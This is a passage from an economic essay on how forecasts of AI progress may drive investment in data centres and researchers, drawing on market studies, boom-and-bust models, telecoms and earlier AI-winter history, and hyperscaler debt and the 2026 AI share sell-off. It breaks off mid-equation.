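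Wachter and Wachter say their estimate shows what managers believe, not whether those beliefs are true, and they discuss the possibility of a bubble. In their model, one AI breakthrough makes managers expect more breakthroughs. They note that this is consistent with Bayesian learning, but also with people giving special weight to recent events. Their slides on the work conclude that either the productivity gains arrive or the investment is the largest misallocation of capital in history.

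### How markets react to news about AI

A better test of the first links in the chain is how investors react to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around each of 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from November 2022 to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because these aren't directly tied to AI companies' profits, so a change in bond prices may mean that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy.

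Yields, the annual returns buyers lock in by holding a bond to maturity, fell around the releases. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some long-term bonds and lasted about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the random dates gave a result as large as the real one about 4 per cent of the time when they looked 15 trading days either side of each date, and 13 per cent of the time when they looked 30 days either side. The 2025 version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, found the same pattern.

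On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users moved their median date for general AI closer around the time of 17 of the releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that moved the date closer. This is the best available evidence that investors outside the technology sector respond to changes in expectations about AI.

The fall in yields around AI model releases is puzzling. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so they should demand higher interest rates, and yields should rise. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall means that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome such as human extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. They also take other explanations seriously. AI's gains might go to wealthy people who save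 most of their income and buy bonds. Or, as Kung, Paron and a co-author suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

Whatever the reason, the direct effect on AI spending must be small. Even if a developer's own borrowing costs fell by the same 0.1 percentage points, it would save only $1 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed.

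The market's reaction to a report by the research firm Citrini shows the effect of a forecast more directly, because the report described an imagined future, not a new product. In late February 2026, Citrini published a scenario in which rapid AI progress puts well-paid office workers out of work, they default on their mortgages, and share prices collapse. The report drew millions of views and contributed to a one-day fall in the S&P 500. Investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm, such as IBM and the software firm Datadog, and bought shares in companies that sell everyday goods, such as the supermarket chain Kroger. Tariffs were also in the news that day, so it's hard to say how much of the fall the report caused, but tariffs alone would not obviously explain which shares investors bought and sold.

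The Citrini episode is evidence that a published scenario can move share prices. But the scenario was a forecast of very fast AI progress, and the market as a whole fell. Investors who believe such a forecast may decide that fast progress would be bad for most companies, including many of the customers that AI developers depend on. A one-day price change also doesn't show that any company altered its plans to build.

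### Pay for researchers

Developers compete for a small number of experienced AI researchers, and the competition intensified sharply in 2025. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and Meta told its employees that such packages went to very few people and were not all signing bonuses. But Meta was clearly willing to pay a great deal. The same month, it invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

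Very high pay offers to AI researchers can make sense even if the employer doesn't believe superintelligence is imminent. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72 billion. A researcher who found a way to get 1 per cent more out of that equipment would be worth up to $720 million, and hiring her from a competitor would also hurt the competitor. High pay may therefore be little evidence about expectations beyond what spending on data centres already provides. It does suggest that managers expect to use the equipment intensively and don't expect AI to replace their best researchers very soon.

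By 2026, much of what AI developers could pay their staff depended on their share valuations. Before its listing, Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding and had set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new employee plan. At the listing price of $83, the options covered shares worth about $147 billion, although holders must pay the exercise price to receive them. The company had about 5,300 employees, and the listing made thousands of them millionaires.

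Changes in investors' beliefs affect hiring through share values faster than they affect spending through computing contracts. When investors become more optimistic, employees' unvested shares gain value, and competitors have to offer more to hire them away. When investors become pessimistic, the developer's job offers are less attractive for the same number of shares, even while its computing bills stay the same.

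### Progress that spending has bought

People who act on forecasts of AI progress can help make them come true. If investors expect better models, they fund more computing power, developers use it to train better models, and the trend continues. The forecaster then appears to have been right, which makes it easier to raise money for the next round.

Anthropic depends heavily on this loop. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Amodei told Patel that a developer that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers, and that a developer without customers couldn't raise money or buy the next year's computing power. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is to use AI to help build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

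The progress that investors take as confirming the forecasts is real, but it is hard to separate from the growth in computing. Amodei estimated that the industry's computing capacity was growing about threefold a year, from 10–15 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026 to perhaps 300 in 2029. If models improve steadily while capacity triples every year, the data don't show how fast they would improve if capacity stayed flat. Someone who extends the trend to 2030 is also assuming that investors will keep paying for that growth, and investors may be doing so because of forecasts like that one.

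The loop is much weaker for profit than for abilities. A developer can nearly always get a somewhat better model by spending more on training, but it can't make customers pay enough to recover the cost. Strong sales can also slow progress for a while. In Amodei's account, a developer that underestimates demand makes more money but has to divert computing power from research to serve its customers.

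### Other reasons to spend

Developers and their customers might have driven much of the same spending without any long-range forecast, and current demand is the most convincing alternative explanation. Anthropic's revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its computing costs fell from 251 to 48 per cent of revenue. A company with customers waiting and a shortage of chips can justify ordering more without a forecast for 2030.

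Current demand explains much of the computing that Anthropic uses now, but most of what it has agreed to buy reflects expectations. According to figures in Observer, only 8 per cent of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has promised in contracts falls due by September 2027, and its existing customers could roughly cover that bill at October's run rate. To justify the other 92 per cent, the company needs some forecast that current sales will last and probably grow.

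The effect of rivalry on spending is harder to separate from the effect of forecasts. When Amodei asked whether a developer would gain much from buying $1 trillion of computing a year instead of $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if its competitor was buying $1 trillion. Wachter and Wachter make a related point about races in which the winner takes most of the market. Five companies that forecast AI progress perfectly might still each expect to win 40 per cent of a market, and together build enough for twice as many customers as exist.

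Companies generally compete over AI because they expect it to be valuable, so rivalry usually adds to the effect of a forecast rather than replacing it. The exception is a company whose managers have no view of their own and copy a competitor for fear of being left behind. An economist could look for this by checking whether firms raise their spending after a competitor's announcement when their own sales forecasts haven't changed.

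Amodei also says that companies have to take risks to counter authoritarian governments, which press reports took to mean China. A government that wanted to win a race against such rivals might support spending that no private investor would. But the evidence that this competition explains what the companies have done so far comes mainly from statements by executives, who have good reason to describe their investments as a patriotic duty.

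Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, a research firm that studies new listings, said that some of the demand for Anthropic's shares may have come from people who did not want to miss a rare opportunity, even if the company's long-term profitability was uncertain. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale. Several of them had another motive, because they sell computing or chips that Anthropic needs and could gain from its spending even if the shares did badly.

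The evidence that cheap finance caused the boom is weaker. Companies have borrowed a lot, and *Amodei Highlights Computing Power, Capex Dilemma Ahead Of Anthropic IPO* (Nayar, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects American companies with good credit ratings to issue a record $2.1 trillion of bonds in 2027, partly because of AI. But the amount borrowed doesn't show that borrowing was cheap. Anthropic's riskier debt was yielding about 8.5 per cent in the autumn, and borrowing costs were rising as it prepared to list. Selling shares was cheaper, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion for roughly 5 per cent of the company. However, the shares were worth that much only because investors expected rapid growth, so this cheap finance was one of the ways forecasts led to spending, rather than a separate cause.

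### Forecasts from people who fear AI

Some of the best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress come from people who consider it dangerous. They publish to warn governments and the public, but an investor can read the same forecast as a reason to invest in AI.

Beliefs about AI progress have turned into investment at least once. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that extrapolated trends in computing and algorithms to argue that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He then started an investment fund with the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the middle of 2025. The essays made his reputation as a forecaster, so they very likely helped him to raise the money. That sum is only 0.4 per cent of what the five firms in Wachter and Wachter's study spent that year. When a fund buys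 existing shares, the money goes to their previous owners, so it helps to build data centres only indirectly, by raising share prices. His readers may have invested much more elsewhere, but that amount is hard to measure.

The effect of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is harder to trace. It warned of disaster, but it also described a future in which OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion within about a year and companies would be investing half a trillion dollars a year in data centres. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an online reply, argued that investors were not betting on anything like this. They valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, at $32 billion. The reply argued that if investors had been paying for the chance of superintelligence, these values should have been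 similar, and that OpenAI's much higher value made more sense as a bet on a famous consumer product.

That account is reasonable for most of the money, but it fits Safe Superintelligence less well. Investors valued the company at $32 billion when it had no product, which is hard to explain without some belief in the forecasts. The spending that *AI 2027* described also happened. The five large firms expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026, although some of that is unrelated to AI. The forecast may have influenced them, or it may have correctly described where the industry was already going.

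Anthropic is a more important example than either publication. Its founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and Amodei's predictions of a "country of geniuses" are both a warning and a reason to buy the shares. Investors who dismissed those predictions could still have bought shares because of the company's $17 billion in quarterly revenue. To measure how much the predictions added to the price, we would need to compare Anthropic with an equally successful developer whose leaders expected little from AI. Such a developer is hard to find, because the leaders of Anthropic's rivals make similar claims. In May 2026, for instance, Musk said that AI would probably double the size of the economy within five or six years.

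## How extrapolation can produce boom and bust

For a boom to turn into a bust, companies have to build more than customers will later pay for, and commit the money before they discover this. That can easily happen when construction takes years. If managers forecast higher demand, spend more to meet it, and the demand arrives, the industry grows without a bust.

### Why shipowners order too many ships

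Cargo shipping shows this problem clearly because a new ship takes years to arrive. When trade picks up, the fleet can't grow immediately, so ships earn much more per day and their owners order new ones. These all arrive together, and trade may have slowed by then.

Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied dry bulk carriers, which transport cargoes such as grain, coal and iron ore. When ships were earning a lot, second-hand ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones, but those who bought then earned low returns afterwards. Greenwood and Hanson conclude that firms overpay for ships and overinvest in booms because they expect strong demand to last longer than it does and underestimate how many ships their competitors will order.

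A made-up example shows how the mistakes combine. Ten owners have 100 ships in total, and each ship must earn $10,000 a day to cover its costs, including the cost of buying it. Each ship's daily earnings rise by $250 for every ship the fleet is short and fall by $250 for every surplus ship. Trade grows until there is work for 120 ships, so earnings rise to $15,000. When new ships arrive two years later, there will be work for only 110.

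| What the owners get wrong | Ships ordered | Daily earnings per ship on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $10,000 |
| They expect work for 120 ships to last | 20 | $7,500 |
| Each expects only half the owners to order | 20 | $7,500 |
| Both | 40 | $2,500 |

Owners who misjudge only their competitors know there is room for ten more ships, but each expects five owners to share the extra work and so orders two ships instead of one. An owner who makes both mistakes orders four. Either mistake alone costs $2,500 per ship per day, but together they cost $7,500. Greenwood and Hanson likewise estimate that modest errors in expectations can cause very large swings in prices and investment.

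Only the mistake about demand is extrapolation. The mistake about competitors resembles the overbuilding that Wachter and Wachter describe among AI companies racing for the same market.

Data centres, like ships, take a long time to build, but the equipment inside them wears out much sooner than a ship does. If it wears out at 25 per cent a year, as Wachter and Wachter assumed for the large technology companies, only 32 per cent of a surplus would remain after four years. A glut of computing power should therefore clear faster than a glut of ships, but the owners also have much less time to wait for customers.

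### When an overvaluation leaves something behind

A boom based on a mistake can still leave the economy permanently richer. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes how an AI boom could do this and why it might fail to.

His model starts from the price of installed capital compared with what it would cost to build, a ratio that economists call Tobin's *q*. If investors value a data centre at $120 million and it costs $100 million to build, *q* is 1.2 and building another one looks attractive. In the model, capital grows each year by:

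growth of capital = ψ × log *q* − δ

Here ψ sets how strongly investment responds to prices, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Caballero uses ψ = 0.4 and δ = 5 per cent for his figures. With these values, *q* has to be about 1.13 for investment just to replace the capital that wears out. At 1.2, capital grows by 2.3 per cent a year.

Normally, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many people to operate them. AI can ease this limit because data centres can do work that would otherwise need people. For a while, companies can add computing power and ordinary equipment together without the return on capital falling. The extra income from AI labour goes to the owners of capital, who in the model save more as they get richer and so accept a lower return on their savings.

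As a result, the economy can settle in either of two steady states, one with little capital and one with much more. Between them is a tipping point. Solving Caballero's equations with his numbers gives:

| | Low-capital state | Tipping point | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 65% | 62% |
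| Wages (low state = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104 |

Caballero stresses that his figures are illustrative and that he has not calibrated the model to the real economy. The table shows how the states differ, but it is not a forecast of how large the gains from AI will be.

If investors are rational, an economy that starts in the low state stays there. The high state would support itself if the economy reached it, but no rational price in the low state makes it worth building enough capital to get there. The economy can leave the low state only if investors believe in an extra return, *x*, that capital doesn't really pay. When they do, they bid up the price of capital, companies build more, and the economy moves towards the tipping point.

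This belief fades as the extra return fails to appear. After *t* years it is:

*x* = *x*₀ / (1 + *h*₀ × *t*)

The formula averages the investors' starting belief with what they have seen since. If *h*₀ is 0.25 a year, they give their starting belief as much weight as four years of evidence. After four years in which the extra return was zero, their expectation falls from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Caballero's own illustration uses *h*₀ = 0.05, so the belief takes twenty years to halve.

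| Years since the boom began | Expected extra return, *h*₀ = 0.25 | Expected extra return, *h*₀ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The outcome depends on whether companies install enough capital before the belief becomes too weak. In the example, capital has to grow by 11 per cent to reach the tipping point. This takes time because owners fund investment by consuming less. Even if they consumed nothing, capital could grow by only about 2.5 per cent a year, so reaching the tipping point would take more than four years. By then, the belief would have fallen to about 4.1 per cent if investors learned slowly and 2.4 per cent if they learned fast.

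We can't tell from these numbers whether 2.4 per cent would be enough, because the belief required to keep the boom going shrinks as capital accumulates, and Caballero only sketches how fast. If capital reaches the tipping point before the belief fails, share prices drift down but the capital stays and keeps growing. If the belief fails first, prices drop suddenly and the extra capital gradually wears out until the economy returns to where it started.

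Two booms with the same technology and initial optimism can therefore end in opposite ways. If critics of AI forecasts persuade investors early enough, they could turn a boom that would have left a lasting gain into one that leaves nothing.

The owners of capital bear the cost. They consume less during the boom, earn a lower return than they expected, and then prices correct. If they start out optimistic enough, they lose overall even when the economy reaches the high state. Workers' wages never fall below their starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails. The model makes a bust look milder than a real one would be, because nobody in it loses a job or defaults on a loan.

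The lasting gain is also sensitive to how fast capital wears out. If 5.2 per cent wears out each year instead of 5, and every other number stays the same, the high-capital state disappears. It could return if capital were more productive, so this doesn't show that a lasting gain is unlikely. But data-centre equipment wears out much faster than 5 per cent a year, and Caballero shows that an overvaluation can leave a permanent benefit without showing that the AI boom will.

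He also does not explain where the initial belief comes from. It could come from forecasts of AI progress, but also from rising share prices or persuasive executives. Investors then revise it by Bayes's rule, so they are more like Farmer and colleagues' forecasters, who start with a mistaken prior, than like people who overreact to news. They extrapolate in the sense that they price capital as if their current estimate of the extra return would last for ever.

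### A rise and fall without a mistake

Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that share prices can also rise and then collapse when everyone is rational. In their model, a few small companies try out a new technology of unknown productivity while the rest of the economy watches. The economy adopts it only if the expected gain passes a threshold, which is higher when switching is expensive or the gain is more uncertain.

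At first, investors can easily bear the technology's risk because they would lose only the small part of their wealth that they put into it. Good results then push up the share prices of the companies using it. But they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and then everyone's wealth depends on it. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return, and prices fall.

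Suppose investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years and want a return of 5 per cent a year. They will pay about $61 for it. Good news raises the expected payment to $150, and the price rises to $92. If the technology then becomes so important that investors want 12 per cent a year, the price falls by almost half, to $48, although they still expect the share to pay $150.

Investors in this model never expect prices to fall. The pattern looks predictable afterwards partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded. Investors at the time couldn't tell which would succeed, and on average they earned a fair return for the risk.

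Pástor and Veronesi find the pattern they expected in the internet boom. They use the NASDAQ index to represent the new economy and compare it with shares on the older New York and American stock exchanges. Both reached their lowest point in 2002, but the NASDAQ rose and fell much more. From 1997 to 2002, the NASDAQ's volatility tripled and its beta, a measure of how strongly its shares move with the whole market, doubled. American productivity growth sped up sharply after 2002. Pástor and Veronesi also find that railway shares fell further than others before and during 1857, around when they think it became clear that America would adopt railways on a large scale.

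This evidence fits Pástor and Veronesi's explanation, but much of it would also fit a boom based on a mistake. Shares usually become more volatile in a crash, and productivity can rise after a bubble if the technology was useful. A better test is whether anything known at the peak predicted the fall. High earnings predicted low returns in shipping, whereas investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model have no such warning. This test would require data on many booms, including those in technologies that failed.

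The rational explanation also covers only part of an investment cycle. The new companies in the model are so small that they use almost none of the economy's capital until everyone adopts the technology. The model can therefore explain why share prices fall, but not why an industry would overbuild data centres by hundreds of billions of dollars. A fall in AI share prices would not by itself prove that earlier forecasts were wrong or that companies had overbuilt.

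### Cycles without forecasts

Investment can even rise and fall repeatedly without anyone making a forecast. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, describe a market with three quantities that affect one another:

- change in supply = *b* × investment − *d* × supply
- change in demand = *r* × demand × (1 − demand / *u*) − α × supply × demand
- change in investment = α × supply × demand − *c* × investment

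Companies invest more when sales (α × supply × demand) are high. The investment increases supply, which satisfies customers and reduces the remaining demand. Sales fall, companies cut investment, and supply shrinks. Demand then recovers towards its limit, *u*, and the cycle repeats.

Whether the swings die out depends on *b*, the amount of supply that each unit of investment creates. If all the other constants are 1, the swings die out when *b* is 4 but continue when it is 7, with the change at about 5.4. Investment that creates a lot of supply can therefore make a market less stable, because companies invest too much before they see from their sales that they should stop.

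Roman and Bertolotti combine this with a model in which each technology follows an S-curve whose ceiling rises with progress in related technologies. Better chips, for example, leave more room for language models to improve. When investment is too high or progress spreads too easily between technologies, the combined model produces irregular booms and busts. They warn that another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse, could occur, and suggest that governments provide more funding when private investment falls.

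Repeated booms in AI would therefore not be enough to show that extrapolation caused them. A company that simply spends more when sales are good could produce the same pattern. The model fits AI less closely than its title suggests. Roman and Bertolotti aim to reproduce broad trends, and their boom-and-bust data come from sales of non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership that people traded for speculation as well as use. The model also gives every technology the same growth rate. It describes a way AI investment could become unstable, but we can't use it to estimate how likely this is or when it would happen.

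### The internet that doubled every 100 days

We can compare these theories with a real forecast from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when people often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko quotes Reed Hundt, a former head of the American telecoms regulator, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko found that internet traffic was growing by about 100 per cent a year.

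These rates differ greatly. A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year. The table compares estimates of traffic on the main American networks with what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from December 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
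| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37,000,000 |

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months was true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about a hundredfold in two years. At the start of 1997, someone who expected this growth to continue was making an ordinary extrapolation from a short and unusual period. By 1999, the claim was about two years out of date. Companies kept the best statistics private, which helps explain why it survived.

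But extrapolation only partly explains the claim. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko traced it to an American government paper of April 1998. That paper cited an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet network companies, that traffic doubled every 100 days. The government had taken the estimate from a paper by another company, Inktomi, which credited it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In a follow-up message, *Re* (2010), Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. Other people had repeated the figure as if it measured how much everyone was using the internet.

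Confusing capacity with demand is especially dangerous in an investment boom. Companies add capacity because they expect demand, so treating that capacity as demand makes their expectations look confirmed. Someone could easily make the same mistake with AI by using the growth of data centres as evidence of customer demand.

Nobody has shown how much of the telecoms investment the claim caused. In *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years*, Odlyzko (2010) noted that people understood the claim in very different ways, and asked people who had worked in the industry what growth they had estimated themselves. According to his summary of the replies, they held many different views of what was happening.

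Companies also had other reasons to build. A 1996 law opened American telecoms to more competition, and several companies laid national networks, each hoping for a large share of the market. They could have built too much even with accurate forecasts, like the shipowners who misjudged their competitors. The telecoms boom is good evidence that a whole industry can repeat a badly outdated growth rate, but weaker evidence that doing so caused the boom.

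The error was more about timing than direction. If a company had built a network for the traffic that the claim implied for December 1998, traffic that doubled every year would have taken about five years to fill it. A company with debts often can't wait that long, even if its cables remain usable.

### The earlier AI winters

AI research has been through two large funding collapses. The first, in the 1970s, followed ambitious forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Programs at the time could prove simple theorems and solve puzzles, and researchers expected the same methods to work on harder problems.

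In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that it had fallen far short of its promises. He emphasised that the number of possibilities a program has to search grows explosively as problems get larger. Britain then sharply cut its support for the field.

This was extrapolation in a broad sense, since researchers projected success on small problems onto large ones rather than extending a measured trend over time, as METR does with time horizons. Governments paid for most of the research and there was little equipment to overbuild, so the collapse also wasn't an investment cycle like the one in shipping. The American cuts also had a cause unrelated to forecasts. From 1969, Congress required military-funded research to have a clearer military purpose, which made open-ended AI research harder to support.

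The collapse of the late 1980s looks more like a commercial bust. Companies had started buying expert systems, programs that follow rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Some were useful. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to choose the parts for customers' orders and reported large savings. Start-ups sold other expert systems and expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language many AI researchers used. Governments also spent more, partly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme and other countries feared falling behind.

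Expert systems were hard to maintain, and they failed in situations their rules didn't cover. Buyers who had seen one succeed at a narrow task had expected too much of the next. But the market for Lisp computers collapsed in 1987 largely because cheaper general-purpose machines had become good enough to run the same programs, so a manufacturer could have forecast the demand for AI software correctly and still gone bankrupt.

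Extrapolation therefore explains more of the first collapse than of the second, where competition from cheaper hardware caused much of the decline. In both cases, the evidence is mostly a record of promises followed by disappointment. It doesn't include funders' repeated forecasts of the same outcome, so economists can't apply their usual tests for overreaction.

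## Whether the AI boom has become such a cycle

AI share prices fell steeply in the autumn of 2026, but spending on data centres did not fall with them. The boom counts as an investment cycle only if companies build more than later returns support and then cut back. Most of those returns are years away, so nobody can observe overbuilding directly yet. We can observe how companies pay for data centres, which matters because a firm that spends its own cash can survive a bad forecast that would ruin one that borrowed.

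### From operating cash to debt

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash that a business brings in before it buys new buildings and equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle is growing by about 23 per cent a year, while their capital expenditure is growing by about 70 per cent. If those trends continue, capital expenditure would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

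The share of operating cash spent on capital expenditure therefore rises by 38 per cent a year (1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38). At that rate, a share of 100 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about 72 per cent a year earlier and 52 per cent the year before that. Another year of the same trends would take it to 138 per cent.

Epoch AI expected Alphabet's spending to exceed its operating cash flow in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028. This extrapolation may have put the dates too late. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish news article on the latest financial review by the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that most hyperscalers spent more than their operating cash flow in 2026.

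The companies are raising the difference from investors. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In June, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to borrow more than $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025. By mid-November they had issued over $200 billion of bonds in the American market alone.

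J.P. Morgan Asset Management argues that companies still fund most of the boom from cash flow, unlike in earlier infrastructure booms. The $200 billion in bonds is consistent with this, at a little over a quarter of the $720–740 billion that Fitzgerald calculated for the four largest spenders. But a company that can pay for only 70 of its 100 planned data centres from its own cash needs lenders for the other 30, and may have to cancel those if lenders become nervous.

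Much of the borrowing doesn't appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a data-centre campus that will cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Meta will rent the campus from 2029 under five four-year leases. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the campus then sells for less than a guaranteed amount, Meta must pay the difference. Either the rent or the guarantee is certain to become a liability, yet accounting rules let Meta leave both off its balance sheet.

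The venture's debt yields 6.58 per cent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. The difference adds over $5 billion of interest over the life of the bond. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra interest because investors value it as a software company, and large debts could lead them to value it as an infrastructure builder instead. Debt covers about 90 per cent of the cost of the campus, so a 10 per cent fall in its value would wipe out the owners' stake and leave lenders relying on Meta's guarantee.

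The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at hyperscalers, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets. Realtid reports that the ECB found over $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the large technology companies in mid-2026, though that total presumably includes contracts other than leases. The ECB also warns that many of the debts will outlast the chips they pay for.

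The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes current valuations as dependent on very ambitious earnings expectations, and warns that circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer, makes real demand hard to gauge. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 billion even though nobody outside the industry has bought anything.

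The ECB compares the rapid move to debt with the dot-com boom and the American mortgage boom of the 2000s, but does not call AI a bubble. It also considers the wave of large share listings a possible sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Its staff estimate that American listings will raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025. Anthropic's listing would account for $81.3 billion, or 38 per cent, of that total. The wave therefore depends heavily on a few giant companies, whereas hundreds of small ones listed in the late 1990s. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, had judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate.

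### The sell-off of October and November

The sell-off centred on companies that build and equip data centres. Nvidia lost 47.5 per cent of its value between 6 October and 20 November. On 5 November, shares tied to data-centre construction led a wider fall (Scripps News, *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). By the next morning, the S&P 500 had fallen 4.4 per cent and the Nasdaq had entered a correction (a fall of at least 10 per cent from a recent peak) (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

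Another steep fall came in the week to 20 November. CadNews' *Wall Street Review*, which summarises other outlets' coverage, puts the Nasdaq's loss that week at about 10 per cent, but reported figures vary. It also dates the start of the correction to that week, two weeks later than Stanciuc does, so its account should be read with some caution.

Anthropic's shares jumped 17 per cent at their debut in the same week. A general loss of faith in AI progress should have hurt developers as well as their suppliers, so the jump suggests that investors were worried about something narrower. However, Anthropic had accepted a lower valuation than it wanted, and its new shareholders may have been buying at a discount.

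Stanciuc links the early-November fall to the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. Such limits would reduce sales of chips and equipment even if every forecast of AI progress and demand were correct. They might help companies that already own data centres, because fewer new sites would compete with theirs. If politics was the main cause, the owners of finished data centres should have lost much less than chipmakers, and a researcher could check whether they did.

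CadNews also mentions a leadership crisis at Nvidia involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The crisis may explain part of Nvidia's fall, but it explains much less about other companies.

Interest rates had a broader effect. Central banks were raising them because energy prices had pushed up inflation, and higher rates raise the return investors want from shares. If a share's value depends on profits ten years away, raising that return from 7 to 8 per cent a year cuts the price by 9 per cent. To cut it by 47.5 per cent, the return would have to double to about 14 per cent. Interest rates alone therefore can't explain most of Nvidia's fall, although investors may also have come to see AI shares as much riskier, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model.

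None of these triggers was a disappointing AI model or a failed forecast, and OpenAI's shortfall against its revenue outlook emerged only in December. The forecasts could still have contributed, because when prices depend on very optimistic expectations, almost any bad news can cause a large fall. In the diagnostic model, optimism fades even without bad news.

### Testing prices for a bubble

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested his view in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). In data going back to 1926, they found 40 episodes in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them the shares then crashed, meaning they fell by 40 per cent or more within two years.

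Yet average returns after these episodes were not unusually low, because many of the other industries kept rising. If half of all booms ended in a 40 per cent loss and half in a 60 per cent gain, for example, the average would be a 10 per cent gain. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise does not predict poor returns on average, but it does predict a much higher risk of a crash. Wang and Chen (2026) note in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the risk was especially high when prices were volatile and companies were issuing many shares.

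AI companies fit this description well enough that a crash was a serious possibility. Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, and 2026 brought record share sales. But the study tested whole industries, so Nvidia's fall alone doesn't count as a crash by its definition. The test is also a poor guide to timing. Anyone who sold Nvidia when its price first doubled, to $36, missed a further fourfold rise. The study also measures only share returns, so it can't show whether companies have built too many data centres.

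Another group of tests examines the shape of the price rise, using an equation such as:

change in price = α + β × previous price + noise

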